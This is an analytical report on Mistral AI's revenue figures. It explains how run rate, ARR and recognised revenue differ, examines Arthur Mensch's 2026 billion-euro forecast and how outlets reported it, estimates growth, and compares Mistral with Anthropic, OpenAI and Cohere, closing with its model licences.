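# Mistral AI's revenue, customers and 2026 billion-euro forecast

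## What is Mistral, and how is an AI company's revenue measured?

Mistral AI is a French artificial intelligence company based in Paris. It develops large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and sells them mostly to companies and governments. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in 2023. In January 2026, Mensch, the chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Mistral should exceed one billion euros ($1.2 billion) in revenue that year, according to an AFP news agency report carried by Telecom Live, *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026).

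The forecast's meaning depends on how "revenue" is defined. Mistral is privately held, and news stories about its sales use at least four different measures, sometimes under the same name.

### The company

The three founders are French researchers who met as students. Mensch came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, Facebook's parent company (Rojas, *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*, 2025). Lample is now chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. Burton and Maini's 2025 company profile, *Mistral AI*, traces the idea for the company to 2021, when the three began discussing their frustration with the industry's turn to proprietary models, which developers keep to themselves. *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023), a notice from École Polytechnique, the engineering school where Mensch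 and Lample studied, dates the founding to February 2023, while Zawya's company record, *MISTRAL AI SAS*, gives 28 April as the day of incorporation.

Mistral became known for giving models away. It released the first, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and claimed that the model beat every open model up to nearly twice its size. The business has since expanded. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists models, developer tools, applications and computing power among the things the company has built, and describes developing tailored systems with customers. In September 2026, Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. By then it operated in 20 countries and worked with more than 125 large companies.

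### Ways to use a model

A language model is in practice a long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run on their own machines, within the terms of its licence. Burton and Maini found that in September 2025 most of Mistral's open models were its smaller ones, released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows any use. Its "premier" models were free only for non-commercial purposes, such as research and personal use, and businesses had to pay for a commercial licence. Someone who downloads an Apache-licensed model owes Mistral nothing, so a popular model can bring in very little money by itself.

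An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The seller usually bills by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Mistral Medium 3, a model from May 2025, cost $0.40 per million input tokens, according to Burton and Maini. A customer that sent ten billion tokens in a month would have owed $4,000, plus a charge for the model's answers. Because the bill depends on usage, it could double or fall to zero the next month.

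On-premises deployment means running the model on computers that the customer owns or controls. A bank, for example, can then use the model on client records without sending the records to an outside company. Mensch told Rojas that Mistral's open approach gave customers "significantly improved data governance" compared with its US competitors. These deals can carry a fixed fee for the licence and engineers' help, regardless of how much text the model processes.

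### Four measures

Recognised revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts for goods and services delivered in a period. If a customer pays in advance, the company counts the money as revenue only as it delivers the goods or services.

A run rate is one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. It shows how fast money is coming in now. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, a summary of a February 2026 Financial Times interview with Mensch, defines Mistral's run rate this way, but its headline calls the same figure "revenues".

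Companies calculate annualized revenue in different ways. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes multiplying the latest month by 12 as the typical method. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, multiplies its last 28 days of usage-billed sales by 13 and adds its monthly subscriptions times 12, according to AIFlow (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters Breakingviews. Thirteen 28-day periods cover 364 days, almost exactly a year. With steady daily usage, multiplying a month by 12 gives a figure about 2% too high for January, which is equivalent to 372 days of sales, and about 8% too low for February, which is equivalent to 336.

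Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, comes from the subscription-software business. *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, by the venture investor Intel Capital, strictly defines it as contracted, predictable revenue expected each year, excluding one-time fees, experimental spending and charges for going over an allowance. *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, by the newsletter writer lesbarclays, calculates it as last year's subscription revenue plus new subscriptions and the growth of existing ones, minus what departing customers used to pay.

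Usage is much looser than that. Some founders use "ARR" to mean "annualized run-rate revenue", which they may project from a quarter, a month, a week or even a day, according to TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026). Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* uses both "ARR" and "run rate" for the same $65 billion figure. Other startups pitch investors on "contracted ARR", which includes signed deals that they have yet to deliver, Palazzolo reports in The Information's *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*. Some also count one-off consulting fees as recurring, according to Palazzolo's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*. Mistral sells its engineers' time alongside its software, so an ARR figure for Mistral is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes that work.

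Contract value is the total that a customer commits to over all the years of a contract. News reports often give it alongside annual sales. The Decoder's 2025 article *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* reports yearly sales of probably more than $100 million and newly signed contracts worth several hundred million. A reader can't add the two figures together, because most of the value of a new multi-year contract counts toward sales in later years.

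### One contract, four figures

Suppose an AI company signs a five-year, €50 million contract in October. It starts service on 1 November, delivers it evenly over the five years, and ends its financial year on 31 December. Each of the 60 months of service is worth about €833,000. The contract adds the following to the company's figures for the year.

| Measure | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
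| Contract value | €50 million | All five years, from the day of signing |
| ARR | €10 million | €50 million divided by five years |
| Run rate in December | €10 million | December's €833,000 times twelve |
| Recognised revenue | €1.67 million | November and December only |

All four figures are correct, and the largest is thirty times the smallest. They also depend on the date. At the end of October, the contract has added nothing to recognised revenue or the run rate, but it has already raised "contracted ARR" by €10 million. If the customer pays for the first year in advance, the company will have received €10 million by the end of December but recognised only €1.67 million as revenue.

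ARR and run rate are equal here only because the service is delivered evenly. Suppose instead that €5 million of the €50 million pays for one-off engineering work, half of it done in November and half in December, and that the accounts treat this work as a separate service. The remaining €45 million comes to €9 million a year, or €750,000 a month. Recognised revenue for the year rises to €6.5 million, and strict ARR is €9 million. December's sales are €3.25 million, which gives a run rate of €39 million, more than four times what the contract will bring in over the following year.

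Reported revenue also depends on how a company counts sales made through partners. Mistral has distribution deals with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, Rojas notes. If a customer pays €100 through such a partner and the partner keeps €20, the AI company might book €100 as revenue and €20 as a cost, or book only €80 as revenue. Anthropic uses the first method, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. US accounting rules permit both, so two companies with identical customers could report different revenue.

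### Growth and the run rate

When sales rise every month, a December run rate overstates the year's sales because it multiplies the highest month by 12. For example, a company that sells €10 million in January and grows by 10% a month will sell €28.5 million in December, a run rate of €342 million. Its actual sales for the year total €214 million, or 62% of the run rate.

The gap depends on the rate of growth. If monthly sales grow by a constant fraction *g*, the year's revenue divided by the December run rate is

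(1/12) × [1 + 1/(1+*g*) + 1/(1+*g*)² + … + 1/(1+*g*)¹¹].

The ratio of a company's revenue for the year to its December run rate is 1 with no growth, about 0.78 with growth of 5% a month, and about 0.44 with growth of 20% a month. A company that grows by 10% a month and reaches a run rate of €1 billion in December has earned about €625 million in revenue that year. To earn €1 billion, it would need a December run rate of about €1.6 billion.

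A run rate is still useful. If a company has multiplied its sales in a year, last year's accounts describe a much smaller business than the one a buyer or lender wants to know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* points out that the metric is flattering because it is based on the latest and fastest month, and adds that investors know to read it that way. Newspaper readers may not know to do so.

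The word "recurring" fits usage-based sales less well than subscriptions. A software subscription commits the customer to a price for a term, so next month's income is largely known. A customer who pays by the token has often made no commitment and can cut its use, or switch to a cheaper model, within days. TechCrunch objects to annualised figures from AI companies for this reason, since the revenue no longer comes from predictable contracts. lesbarclays says that multiplying monthly recurring revenue by twelve is not "wrong", but that investors may discount the result if customers have no minimum term or leave often. Some usage is steadier. A company that uses a model for its daily invoice processing will probably send about as many invoices next month. It could also have agreed to a minimum spend, which would make part of its usage contracted, but an outsider can't tell from the run rate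 how much usage is covered by such agreements.

### What a private French company must file

Audited accounts would settle most of these questions, and French law requires private companies to file them. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), a flexible kind of joint-stock company. French Business Law's *Article L232-23 of the French Commercial code* requires every joint-stock company to file its annual financial statements with the court registry, along with the auditors' report and any consolidated accounts, which include subsidiaries. A parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale's *Dépôt dématérialisé des comptes annuels des sociétés sur le guichet unique* (2023) lists the SAS among the types of company that must file. An unlisted company does not have to file its management report but must make it available to anyone who asks.

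The deadline is one month after the shareholders approve the accounts, or two months for electronic filing. The members of an SAS may choose how long approval takes, and most allow six months, according to Service-Public's *Submission of the annual accounts of a business*, a French government guide. The Greffe du tribunal de commerce de Paris, the registry of the Paris commercial court, gives 31 July as the deadline for a company whose financial year ended the previous 31 December, if its shareholders meet within six months. Electronic filing would move that to the end of August. On this timetable, accounts for 2026 would reach the registry in the summer of 2027.

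Smaller companies can keep some or all of their accounts out of public view. Even the most limited concession, a simplified balance sheet, requires a company to meet two of three tests: total assets of no more than €25 million, sales of no more than €50 million, and no more than 250 employees. By 2026 Mistral was far too large to qualify, with more than a thousand staff and billions of euros in new capital. The penalties for not filing are light for a business of that size. Service-Public lists a fine of €1,500, or €3,000 for a repeat offence, although a court can also order the company to file within a month and often adds a penalty for each day of delay.

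Listed companies publish much sooner. LightOn, a smaller French AI company listed on Euronext, released its 2024 sales in *FY 2024 Revenue* (2025) on 3 February 2025, about a month after the year ended. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that a listing was the natural path "at some point" but that Mistral was not looking for one yet. Mistral still saw no need for one in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*.

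Until a year's accounts reach the registry, the public figures for that year come mostly from press interviews with Mensch, which seldom give more than a total. Morningstar's list of what investors could not see at Anthropic before its stock-market filing became public also applies to Mistral: audited earnings, profit margins, cash flow, the share of sales from the largest customers, and how much usage is under contract.

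## What did Arthur Mensch forecast at Davos?

Mensch made the forecast on 22 January 2026, in a Bloomberg TV interview that lasted just under ten minutes. Most of the conversation was about geopolitics, China and competition with US companies. The question about Mistral's revenue came about halfway through, and Mensch answered it in a few words.

### The exchange on Bloomberg TV

The fullest record of Mensch's forecast is a transcript on the video site Dailymotion. Software probably produced it, since "advanced chips" appears as "advanced ships", but the passage about money is clear. The interviewer asked, "Do you have a revenue goal for this year?" Mensch said that Mistral did, and added, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year." He didn't name a currency or say whether he meant total revenue for 2026 or the annual pace that sales would reach by December.

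The next question was about capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Mensch expected to spend "around a billion" that year on computing clusters. When the interviewer repeated this as "one trillion euros", Mensch replied "I said one billion" and did not correct the currency. This is the only hint in the exchange that he was thinking in euros, and it concerns spending rather than revenue.

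The interviewer ended by asking whether Mistral was looking for companies to buy. Mensch said it was "in the process of doing a few and looking at a few opportunities". The AFP report in Citizen Digital's *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026) left out "doing a few", the words that showed some purchases were already under way. Mistral bought Koyeb, a cloud software platform, in February and completed its purchase of Emmi AI, which builds AI for engineering simulations, in May, according to VentureBeat (2026).

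A late-year acquisition would help Mistral more with a run-rate target than with an annual revenue target. A company bought at the start of November adds two months of its sales to the buyer's revenue for the year, but twelve times its December sales to the buyer's December run rate. Koyeb and Emmi AI were probably both too small to matter much to a billion-euro target.

### How the target was reported

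AFP specified what Mensch had left open, reporting that Mistral should top one billion euros in revenue "this year", and news outlets in several countries ran the report. Some changed it further. Le Monde's introduction, as reposted in climateerinvest's blog post *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026* (2026), said that "earnings" would pass a billion euros. In financial English, earnings usually means profit, and Mistral had none. The startup news site Maddyness added "in revenue" to its quotation from Mensch, though those words aren't in the transcript. It also has "exceed" where Mensch said "cross", so someone may have translated the sentence into French and back.

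A different target appeared three weeks later, in February, when the Financial Times interviewed Mensch. The Decoder summarised the company's aim as $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Mensch gave Forbes the most precise forecast in April, when he said Mistral was on track to make around $80 million a month by December, according to the copy of the Forbes profile in QOSHE's *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026). That is an annual run rate of $960 million, just under $1 billion.

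Mensch returned to the original wording in May, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's official record, *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), quotes him as saying "nous visons 1 milliard de revenus d'ici à la fin de l'année" ("we are aiming for 1 billion in revenue by the end of the year"). He again gave no currency for the target, but earlier in the same sentence he had valued the company at €12 billion. VentureBeat reported that Mistral disclosed a target of €1 billion in revenue for 2026 at a conference in Paris that month. The same article also quotes an earlier description of Mistral as on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, without noting the difference.

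Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, mixed run rate with revenue, writing that Mistral's run rate had exceeded $400 million and was on track to surpass $1 billion "in revenue" by the end of the year.

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, was the last to restate the forecast, on the day of the September funding round. He told Reuters that Mistral's annual recurring revenue was on course to reach $1 billion by December (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). The article doesn't give Mistral's definition of annual recurring revenue.

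### Euros and dollars

Reuters put the exchange rate that day at $1 = €0.8603. At that rate, $1 billion is €860 million, so the dollar target is 14% lower than the euro target, even if both use the same measure.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Target | Measure | In euros at the September rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Dailymotion | "a billion" | Unclear | Unclear |
| January | Citizen Digital | €1 billion | Revenue for 2026 | €1 billion |
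| February | The Decoder | $1 billion | ARR at year-end | €860 million |
| April | QOSHE | $80 million a month | Monthly sales by December | €826 million a year |
| May | Assemblée nationale | "1 milliard" | Unclear | Probably €1 billion |
| May | VentureBeat | €1 billion | Revenue for 2026 | €1 billion |
| September | Landauro and Howcroft | $1 billion | ARR at year-end | €860 million |

The euro equivalent of a dollar target also changes with the exchange rate. A company that bills in euros needs €909 million of sales to report $1 billion if one euro buys $1.10, but only €833 million if the dollar weakens and one euro buys $1.20. Mistral has customers on both sides of the Atlantic, so the effect on its figures would be smaller.

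### From a run rate to a year's revenue

The choice of measure affects the figure more than the currency does. In February, PYMNTS reported a run rate "north of $400 million", which reflects January sales and allows a rough calculation for the whole year.

The calculation needs four assumptions:

- January's run rate was exactly $400 million, which means sales of $33.3 million that month.
- December's run rate is exactly $1 billion, which means sales of $83.3 million.
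- Mistral's "annual recurring revenue" is the same thing as its run rate.
- Sales rise smoothly in between.

Suppose first that sales grow by the same percentage every month. They have to multiply by 2.5 in the eleven steps from January to December. The eleventh root of 2.5 is about 1.087, so the monthly growth rate *g* is 8.7%. The twelve months then add up to

$33.3 million × [(1 + *g*)¹² − 1] / *g* ≈ $659 million.

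If sales grow continuously instead of in monthly steps, the answer is $655 million.

If sales instead rise in a straight line, by about $4.5 million each month, the average month is $58.3 million, halfway between January and December, and the year's total is $700 million. This total is higher because more of the growth comes early in the year.

At the September exchange rate, these results come to between €560 million and €600 million. If January's run rate was $450 million, revenue for the year would be only between $25 million and $33 million higher.

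The same method shows what Mistral would need in order to book €1 billion, or $1.16 billion, within the year.

| Path of sales | December run rate | Revenue for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 8.7% a month | $1 billion | $659 million (€567 million) |
| Straight line | $1 billion | $700 million (€602 million) |
| Constant growth of 18% a month | $2.5 billion | $1.16 billion (€1 billion) |
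| Straight line | $1.9 billion | $1.16 billion (€1 billion) |

If sales grew by the same percentage each month, December's would have to be about $205 million, six times January's. Mensch gave Forbes a forecast of $80 million, which is less than 40% of that.

Sales don't rise smoothly, especially at a company that signs a few large contracts. But on any path to a $1 billion run rate in December, Mistral's revenue for the year would be below €1 billion, as long as no earlier month exceeded December. In the most favourable case, monthly revenue would jump to December's level in February, giving one month at $33.3 million and eleven at $83.3 million, a total of $950 million, or €817 million. If the jump came only in December, the total would be $450 million.

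The third assumption could fail if Mistral's ARR leaves out one-off engineering work, because total revenue could then be higher than the ARR suggests. But to reach €1 billion this way, Mistral would need roughly $460 million to $500 million of one-off sales in 2026, at least 40% of the year's total revenue.

### Which did Mensch mean?

Read plainly, the exchange suggests that Mensch was forecasting revenue for the year. The interviewer asked for a revenue goal "for this year", and Mensch accepted the question as asked. Seconds later he gave a figure for capital expenditure "this year", which can only be a total, and nothing suggests that he had switched to a different kind of number. AFP's reporters understood him that way, and so, apparently, did whoever prepared the announcement at Mistral's own conference four months later, if VentureBeat reported it accurately.

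His testimony in May only weakly supports this reading. He described the target as "revenus", a loose word in French, where the usual accounting term for a company's sales is *chiffre d'affaires*. He used the accounting term in the same testimony to describe how Mistral's sales divide between France and the rest of Europe. He may have avoided it for the target because he had a pace in mind, but he also used "revenus" for the yearly sales of a hypothetical data centre.

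The phrase "cross a billion by the end of the year" could mean that Mistral's run rate will pass a billion by then or that its total sales for the year will.

The later statements are better evidence. Whenever Mensch or Bergqvist gave a financial reporter a target with a defined measure, it was for the pace of revenue at the end of the year. In February and September the measure was recurring revenue, and in April it was monthly sales. If Mensch had expected €1 billion of sales during 2026, Mistral would have had to cut its forecast by about 40% within three weeks of Davos. A cut that large would have been odd at a time when Mensch was telling the Financial Times that sales had grown twentyfold in a year.

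Mistral's sales at the time also support this reading. Mensch would have known roughly how much the company was selling each month when he spoke. Sales were about $33 million in January, so reaching a billion euros in revenue for the year required 18% growth every month until December. A billion-dollar run rate required less than half that monthly growth. Both are fast, but only the second matches what he told Forbes in April.

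Mensch most likely gave the run rate he expected at year-end in answer to a question about a different measure. Founders often call run rates "revenue", so he may not have been trying to mislead anyone, but his answer still gave the public an inflated picture. A reader of the AFP report would expect 2026 sales to roughly equal the planned spending on chips and infrastructure. If he meant the year-end run rate and the spending figure was in euros, sales would cover only about 60% of that spending.

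Whether Mistral meets its target may also depend on which reading is used. Sales of €600 million in its 2026 accounts would be €400 million short of the target AFP reported, but consistent with the one Bergqvist gave Reuters.

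## How fast has Mistral's revenue grown?

Mensch told the Financial Times on 11 February 2026 that Mistral's run rate had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. That twentyfold increase averages 28% a month, or a doubling about every 12 weeks. Most of the growth seems to have come before September 2025, because Mistral had already reported €300 million of annual recurring revenue by then.

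### The published figures

| Period | Figure | Measure | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $20 million | Run rate | Mensch, a year later | PYMNTS |
| 2025, before September | Probably over $100 million | Annual sales | Financial Times | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | €300 million | ARR | Mistral | Maddyness |
| January 2026 | Over $400 million | Run rate | Mensch | PYMNTS |
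| December 2026 (forecast) | $1 billion | ARR | Johan Bergqvist, finance chief | Landauro and Howcroft |

The $400 million figure is dated January because it reflects that month's sales. Many other publications give the same figure, but they all seem to rely on Mensch. Sharecast News (2026) took it from the Financial Times on the day of the interview. *Mistral*, Ostrovsky's (2026) short profile for TIME magazine, still used it on 30 April. Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* presents it as an estimate by the research firm Sacra, but the amount, month and twentyfold growth all match what Mensch said. None of them adds separate evidence, such as accounts or customer bills.

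The $100 million figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The Decoder also reported Mensch's statement that revenue had tripled since early 2025. Tripling $20 million gives only $60 million, and reaching $100 million would require a starting figure of $33 million. The two statements may use different measures. "Annual sales" could mean Mistral's expected sales for all of 2025, since smooth growth from $20 million to $400 million would produce about $112 million that year. It could also include part of the contracts, worth several hundred million dollars, that Mistral had recently signed.

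### Monthly growth

Calculating a constant monthly growth rate for each period requires converting the September 2025 figure of €300 million to dollars. Mistral raised money that month at a valuation of €11.7 billion, which Asplund gives as $13.8 billion. That implies about $1.18 per euro, or $354 million for the September figure. The calculation below treats ARR and run rate as the same thing and takes "over $400 million" as exactly $400 million.

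| Period | Start | End | Monthly growth | Run rate added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 | $20 million | $400 million | 28% | $32 million |
| January to September 2025 | $20 million | $354 million | 43% | $42 million |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | $354 million | $400 million | 3% | $12 million |
| January to December 2026 (target) | $400 million | $1 billion | 9% | $55 million |

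On these figures, Mistral's sales grew almost 18-fold in eight months and then by only 13% in the next four. To reach $1 billion in December 2026, they would have to grow almost three times as fast as they did that autumn.

The target is harder to reach than the percentages suggest. Mistral needs to grow 9% a month, far less than the 28% it averaged in the year to January 2026, but from a base 20 times as large. In dollars, it has to add more to its run rate each month in 2026 than it did even during the fast growth of early 2025.

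### Why growth looks so slow in late 2025

Part of the answer could be that "north of $400 million" meant well above $400 million. A January run rate of $450 million would mean growth of about 6% a month since September. Growth of 9% a month, which the 2026 target requires, would have brought the run rate to about $494 million, and a chief executive with that figure would probably have said "nearly $500 million".

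Exchange rates explain almost nothing. Growth would have been 9% a month only if the €300 million had been worth $287 million in September, or about 96 cents per euro. The euro was worth about $1.18 then, and AFP's conversion of €1 billion to $1.2 billion in January suggests the rate had barely changed since.

The monthly growth rate also depends on which month's sales Mistral used for its September figure. If it used August's, the 13% increase took five months instead of four, and growth was only 2.5% a month.

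A more likely explanation is that the September figure included contracts that Mistral had not yet started billing for, which the January run rate would have left out. If Mistral's sales grew by 28% every month of the year, the September run rate would have been $147 million, and the other $207 million of ARR, almost 60% of the total, would have been signed but not yet billed. A much smaller unbilled share would also explain most of the slowdown. If sales were growing by 9% a month that autumn, the September run rate was $287 million and unbilled contracts made up 19% of the ARR.

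Earlier in 2025, The Decoder reported several hundred million dollars of new contracts, which fits this explanation because a large customer can sign months before its system is ready to use. But Mistral hasn't published its definition of ARR, so the slowdown could also be real. A company that depends on a few large contracts can easily have four slow months between them.

The definition of ARR also matters for the 2026 forecast, because Bergqvist stated the December target in ARR. If 19% of the $1 billion is unbilled contracts, the December run rate would be about $810 million. Assuming constant monthly growth from January, 2026 revenue would then be about $580 million, compared with about $660 million if ARR and run rate are the same.

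### The missing accounts

Mistral's 2025 accounts could help settle the question. If sales grew steadily by 28% a month, the accounts should show about $112 million, or €95 million at the September 2025 exchange rate. The total should be much higher if Mistral was already billing at a rate of €300 million a year in September. In that case, if sales grew at one constant rate up to September and another after it, they would total $188 million, or about €160 million. If they rose in a straight line up to September, the total would be about $234 million, or almost €200 million.

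Online searches turn up no filed accounts for 2023, 2024 or 2025, and no press reports of the revenue or net result in them. The accounts may still be in the registry, or French business newspapers may have covered them in subscriber-only articles. If Mistral's financial year ends in December and the company followed the usual timetable, its 2025 accounts were due by the end of August 2026.

Mistral may also have been small enough in its early years to fall within two of the three size limits and keep part of its accounts private. Its run rate at the start of 2025 was well under the €50 million sales limit, and The Decoder put its staff that year at about 250, the employee limit.

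The $20 million run rate Mensch gave in the interview means that Mistral sold about $1.7 million in January 2025. If no month in 2024 was higher, revenue for that year was at most $20 million. This limit might not hold if a large one-off licence fee made one month in 2024 much bigger than January 2025.

Statistics sites give higher numbers. Latka's *Mistral AI revenue, valuation & funding* lists $10 million for December 2023 and $42 million for December 2024, with no source for either. If the $42 million is an annual run rate, Mistral's sales halved between December 2024 and January 2025. If it is revenue for the year, Mistral sold an average of $3.5 million a month in 2024, twice what it sold in January 2025. The $30 million for 2024 that other sites repeat has the same problem, since it implies an average of $2.5 million a month, which is also more than Mistral sold in January 2025.

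Latka is also unreliable for later dates. It lists revenue of $100 million for November 2025, two months after Mistral reported €300 million. It also estimates that Mistral had 350 employees in June 2026, when the company had more than a thousand. One entry, $60 million for March 2025, is credited to TechCrunch and matches Mensch's statement that revenue had tripled since the start of the year.

Anyone who finds the accounts will need to check which companies they cover, because Mistral's computing business may be spread across several legal entities. *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), a notice in BODACC, the French government's bulletin of company announcements, records the creation of Mistral Compute 9, which will buy, rent out and maintain computing equipment for AI. The company has €1 of capital and Mensch as its president, and the number in its name suggests that there are other such companies.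 If customers pay these companies directly, the parent company's own accounts will leave those sales out. Only consolidated accounts would be comparable with the totals that Mensch gives in interviews.

### Losses

Mistral's losses are unknown without its accounts, but its fundraising gives a rough upper limit on the cash it had used by September 2025. Sacra's *Mistral* puts the company's total funding at $1.28 billion as of 2024. Before its next big round closed in September 2025, Mistral could not have spent more than about $1.28 billion beyond what it received from customers and lenders. That limit covers more than two years of research, salaries and computing. The actual figure was probably well below it, since startups usually raise new money before the old money runs out.

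Mistral's US competitors spent far more. Burton and Maini found that OpenAI burned about $5.5 billion in 2024 to generate $3.6 billion in revenue, while Anthropic spent $5.6 billion to generate about $1 billion. Each used more than four times as much that year as Mistral had raised since its founding.

Mistral's small losses up to 2025 are a poor guide to 2026. Mensch plans to spend about a billion on computing clusters that year, close to the total that investors had put in by 2024. Most of that spending won't appear as a loss straight away, because companies spread the cost of chips and buildings in their accounts over the years they use them.

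### Progress since February 2026

Mistral doesn't seem to have published a new revenue figure since February. In September, Bergqvist said the $1 billion target was on track but didn't give the current ARR. Mensch was more optimistic on CNBC, saying he expected "to be beating" the target if current trends continued, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). The newest figure on Latka's page, updated on 30 October, was still the $400 million from February.

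When Bergqvist said on 8 September that Mistral was "on track", August was the last full month. Being on track would have meant an August run rate of about $720 million if the run rate had grown by the same percentage each month since January, or about $780 million if it had grown by the same dollar amount. By November it should have reached between $920 million and $945 million.

Bergqvist may have meant "on track" more loosely. A company with a run rate of only $500 million in August could still call itself on track if it had signed large contracts due to start in the autumn. It would need to grow by 19% a month for four months. Mistral grew faster than that in early 2025, but from a much smaller base.

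Mistral's number of large customers has grown much more slowly than its revenue must grow to meet its target. It had more than 100 large customers in February and more than 125 in September. If all of its sales came from large customers, they were paying an average of up to $4 million a year each in January. To reach $1 billion with 125 customers, that average would have to double to $8 million. Mistral also sells to consumers and small developers, so the true averages are lower, but most of the growth in 2026 probably has to come from existing customers spending more or new ones signing much larger deals.

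An average of $4 million per customer would already be high by earlier standards. Nordic9's *Intel updates*, an undated commentary that discusses 2024 revenue, modelled Mistral's sales on 100 customers each paying $800,000 a year. That gave annual recurring revenue of $80 million, a fifth of the run rate that Mensch later reported for January 2026.

### Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

Landauro and Howcroft report Bergqvist's claim that the September funding round made Mistral the fastest-growing company in Europe, but they don't specify how growth was measured. Asplund's figures show that Mistral's percentage growth was high compared with that of other AI developers, including Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with Mistral for business and government customers in Europe.

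| Company | Annualised revenue | Date | Growth over a year | Equivalent monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $400 million | January 2026 | 20 times | 28% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion | February 2026 | About 9 times | 20% |
| Cohere | $240 million | 2025 | 3.9 times | 12% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | 2025 | 3.3 times | 11% |

Mistral ranks first in growth rate partly because it started from only $20 million in annualised sales. It added $380 million to reach $400 million, while Anthropic added more than $12 billion over a similar period.

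It is fairer to compare Mistral with Anthropic when Anthropic was about as large as Mistral is now. According to Nordic9, Anthropic was "said to be" close to $1 billion in ARR in 2024, up from $200 million. If that took a year, its revenue grew by about 14% a month. At that pace, Anthropic would have taken about seven months to grow from $400 million to $1 billion, compared with the eleven months Mistral has to reach its target.

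Nordic9's figures are hearsay, and they conflict with Burton and Maini's figure of about $1 billion for Anthropic's 2024 revenue. If Anthropic's run rate rose steadily from $200 million to $1 billion during the year, its sales were only about $530 million. Burton and Maini may have mistaken a year-end run rate for a year's revenue, a confusion that also surrounds Mistral's forecast. If their figure is right, Anthropic passed a $1 billion run rate before the end of 2024 and grew faster than Nordic9's figures suggest. In both cases, Anthropic grew faster than Mistral plans to.

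OpenAI was already well past this size by 2024, so its recent growth isn't directly comparable. Its annualised revenue still grew by about 11% a month in 2025, ending the year 50 times as large as Mistral's. Mistral needs to grow by 9% a month in 2026 to meet its target. Large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones in percentage terms, so this target is modest by the standards of the leading US developers.

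Mistral's revenue grew faster than Anthropic's in 2025 but more slowly after that. Asplund's growth figure implies that Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $1.6 billion in early 2025, nearly 80 times Mistral's. A year later, it was 35 times Mistral's. Anthropic's run rate has since passed $65 billion, according to The Next Web, so even if Mistral reaches $1 billion in December, Anthropic's revenue will be at least 65 times as large.

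## What do Mistral's customers pay for?

Anyone can download Mistral Large 3, the company's main model from December 2025, and use it in a business without paying Mistral. Customers still pay the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some pay to license models that aren't free for business use. Others pay Mistral to run a model for them, adapt it to their data, or supply finished software built on it. Mistral hasn't published how much revenue comes from each, so the best public evidence is its licences and list prices.

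### Free and paid licences

The licence on a model's weights determines who has to pay. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) compares the licences in Mistral's catalogue as of 9 October 2026. Later that month, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, its newest and largest model. Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains the terms of that release. The table also draws on *Prezzi*, the Italian version of Mistral's price list from June 2026.

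| Model | Licence | Can a company run it for free? |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3, Small 4, Ministral 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Yes, unless it sells access to hosted models |
| Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Under conditions, probably a revenue limit |
| Voxtral TTS (speech) | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No, non-commercial use only |
| OCR 3 (document reading), Codestral (code) | "Premier" | No, it needs a commercial licence |

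Under Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a company loses all rights if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month, equivalent to $240 million a year. It must then ask Mistral for a commercial licence or use the model on Mistral's own servers. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source* notes that the revenue limit also covers modified versions, so a large company can't avoid it by using someone else's adaptation. Medium 3.5 has a licence of the same name, probably with similar terms.

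Most of the 125 large companies that Mistral counts as customers are probably over that limit. The November 2026 version of Mistral's *Pricing* recommends Medium "for most tasks and coding", so a large company probably has to pay for the model it is most likely to want. A startup can use the same model for free and become a paying customer if it grows.

The restriction on Large 4 affects a different group, companies that sell "model as a service", which means giving outsiders access to a hosted model and substantial control over what goes into it. A company needs a paid licence if it or an affiliate does this. Otherwise, a company of any size can run the model internally or build it into software it sells. The licence doesn't specify how freely a product's users can write their own prompts before the company needs a paid licence, so Cornelißen advises companies building products that allow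 this to ask Mistral first.

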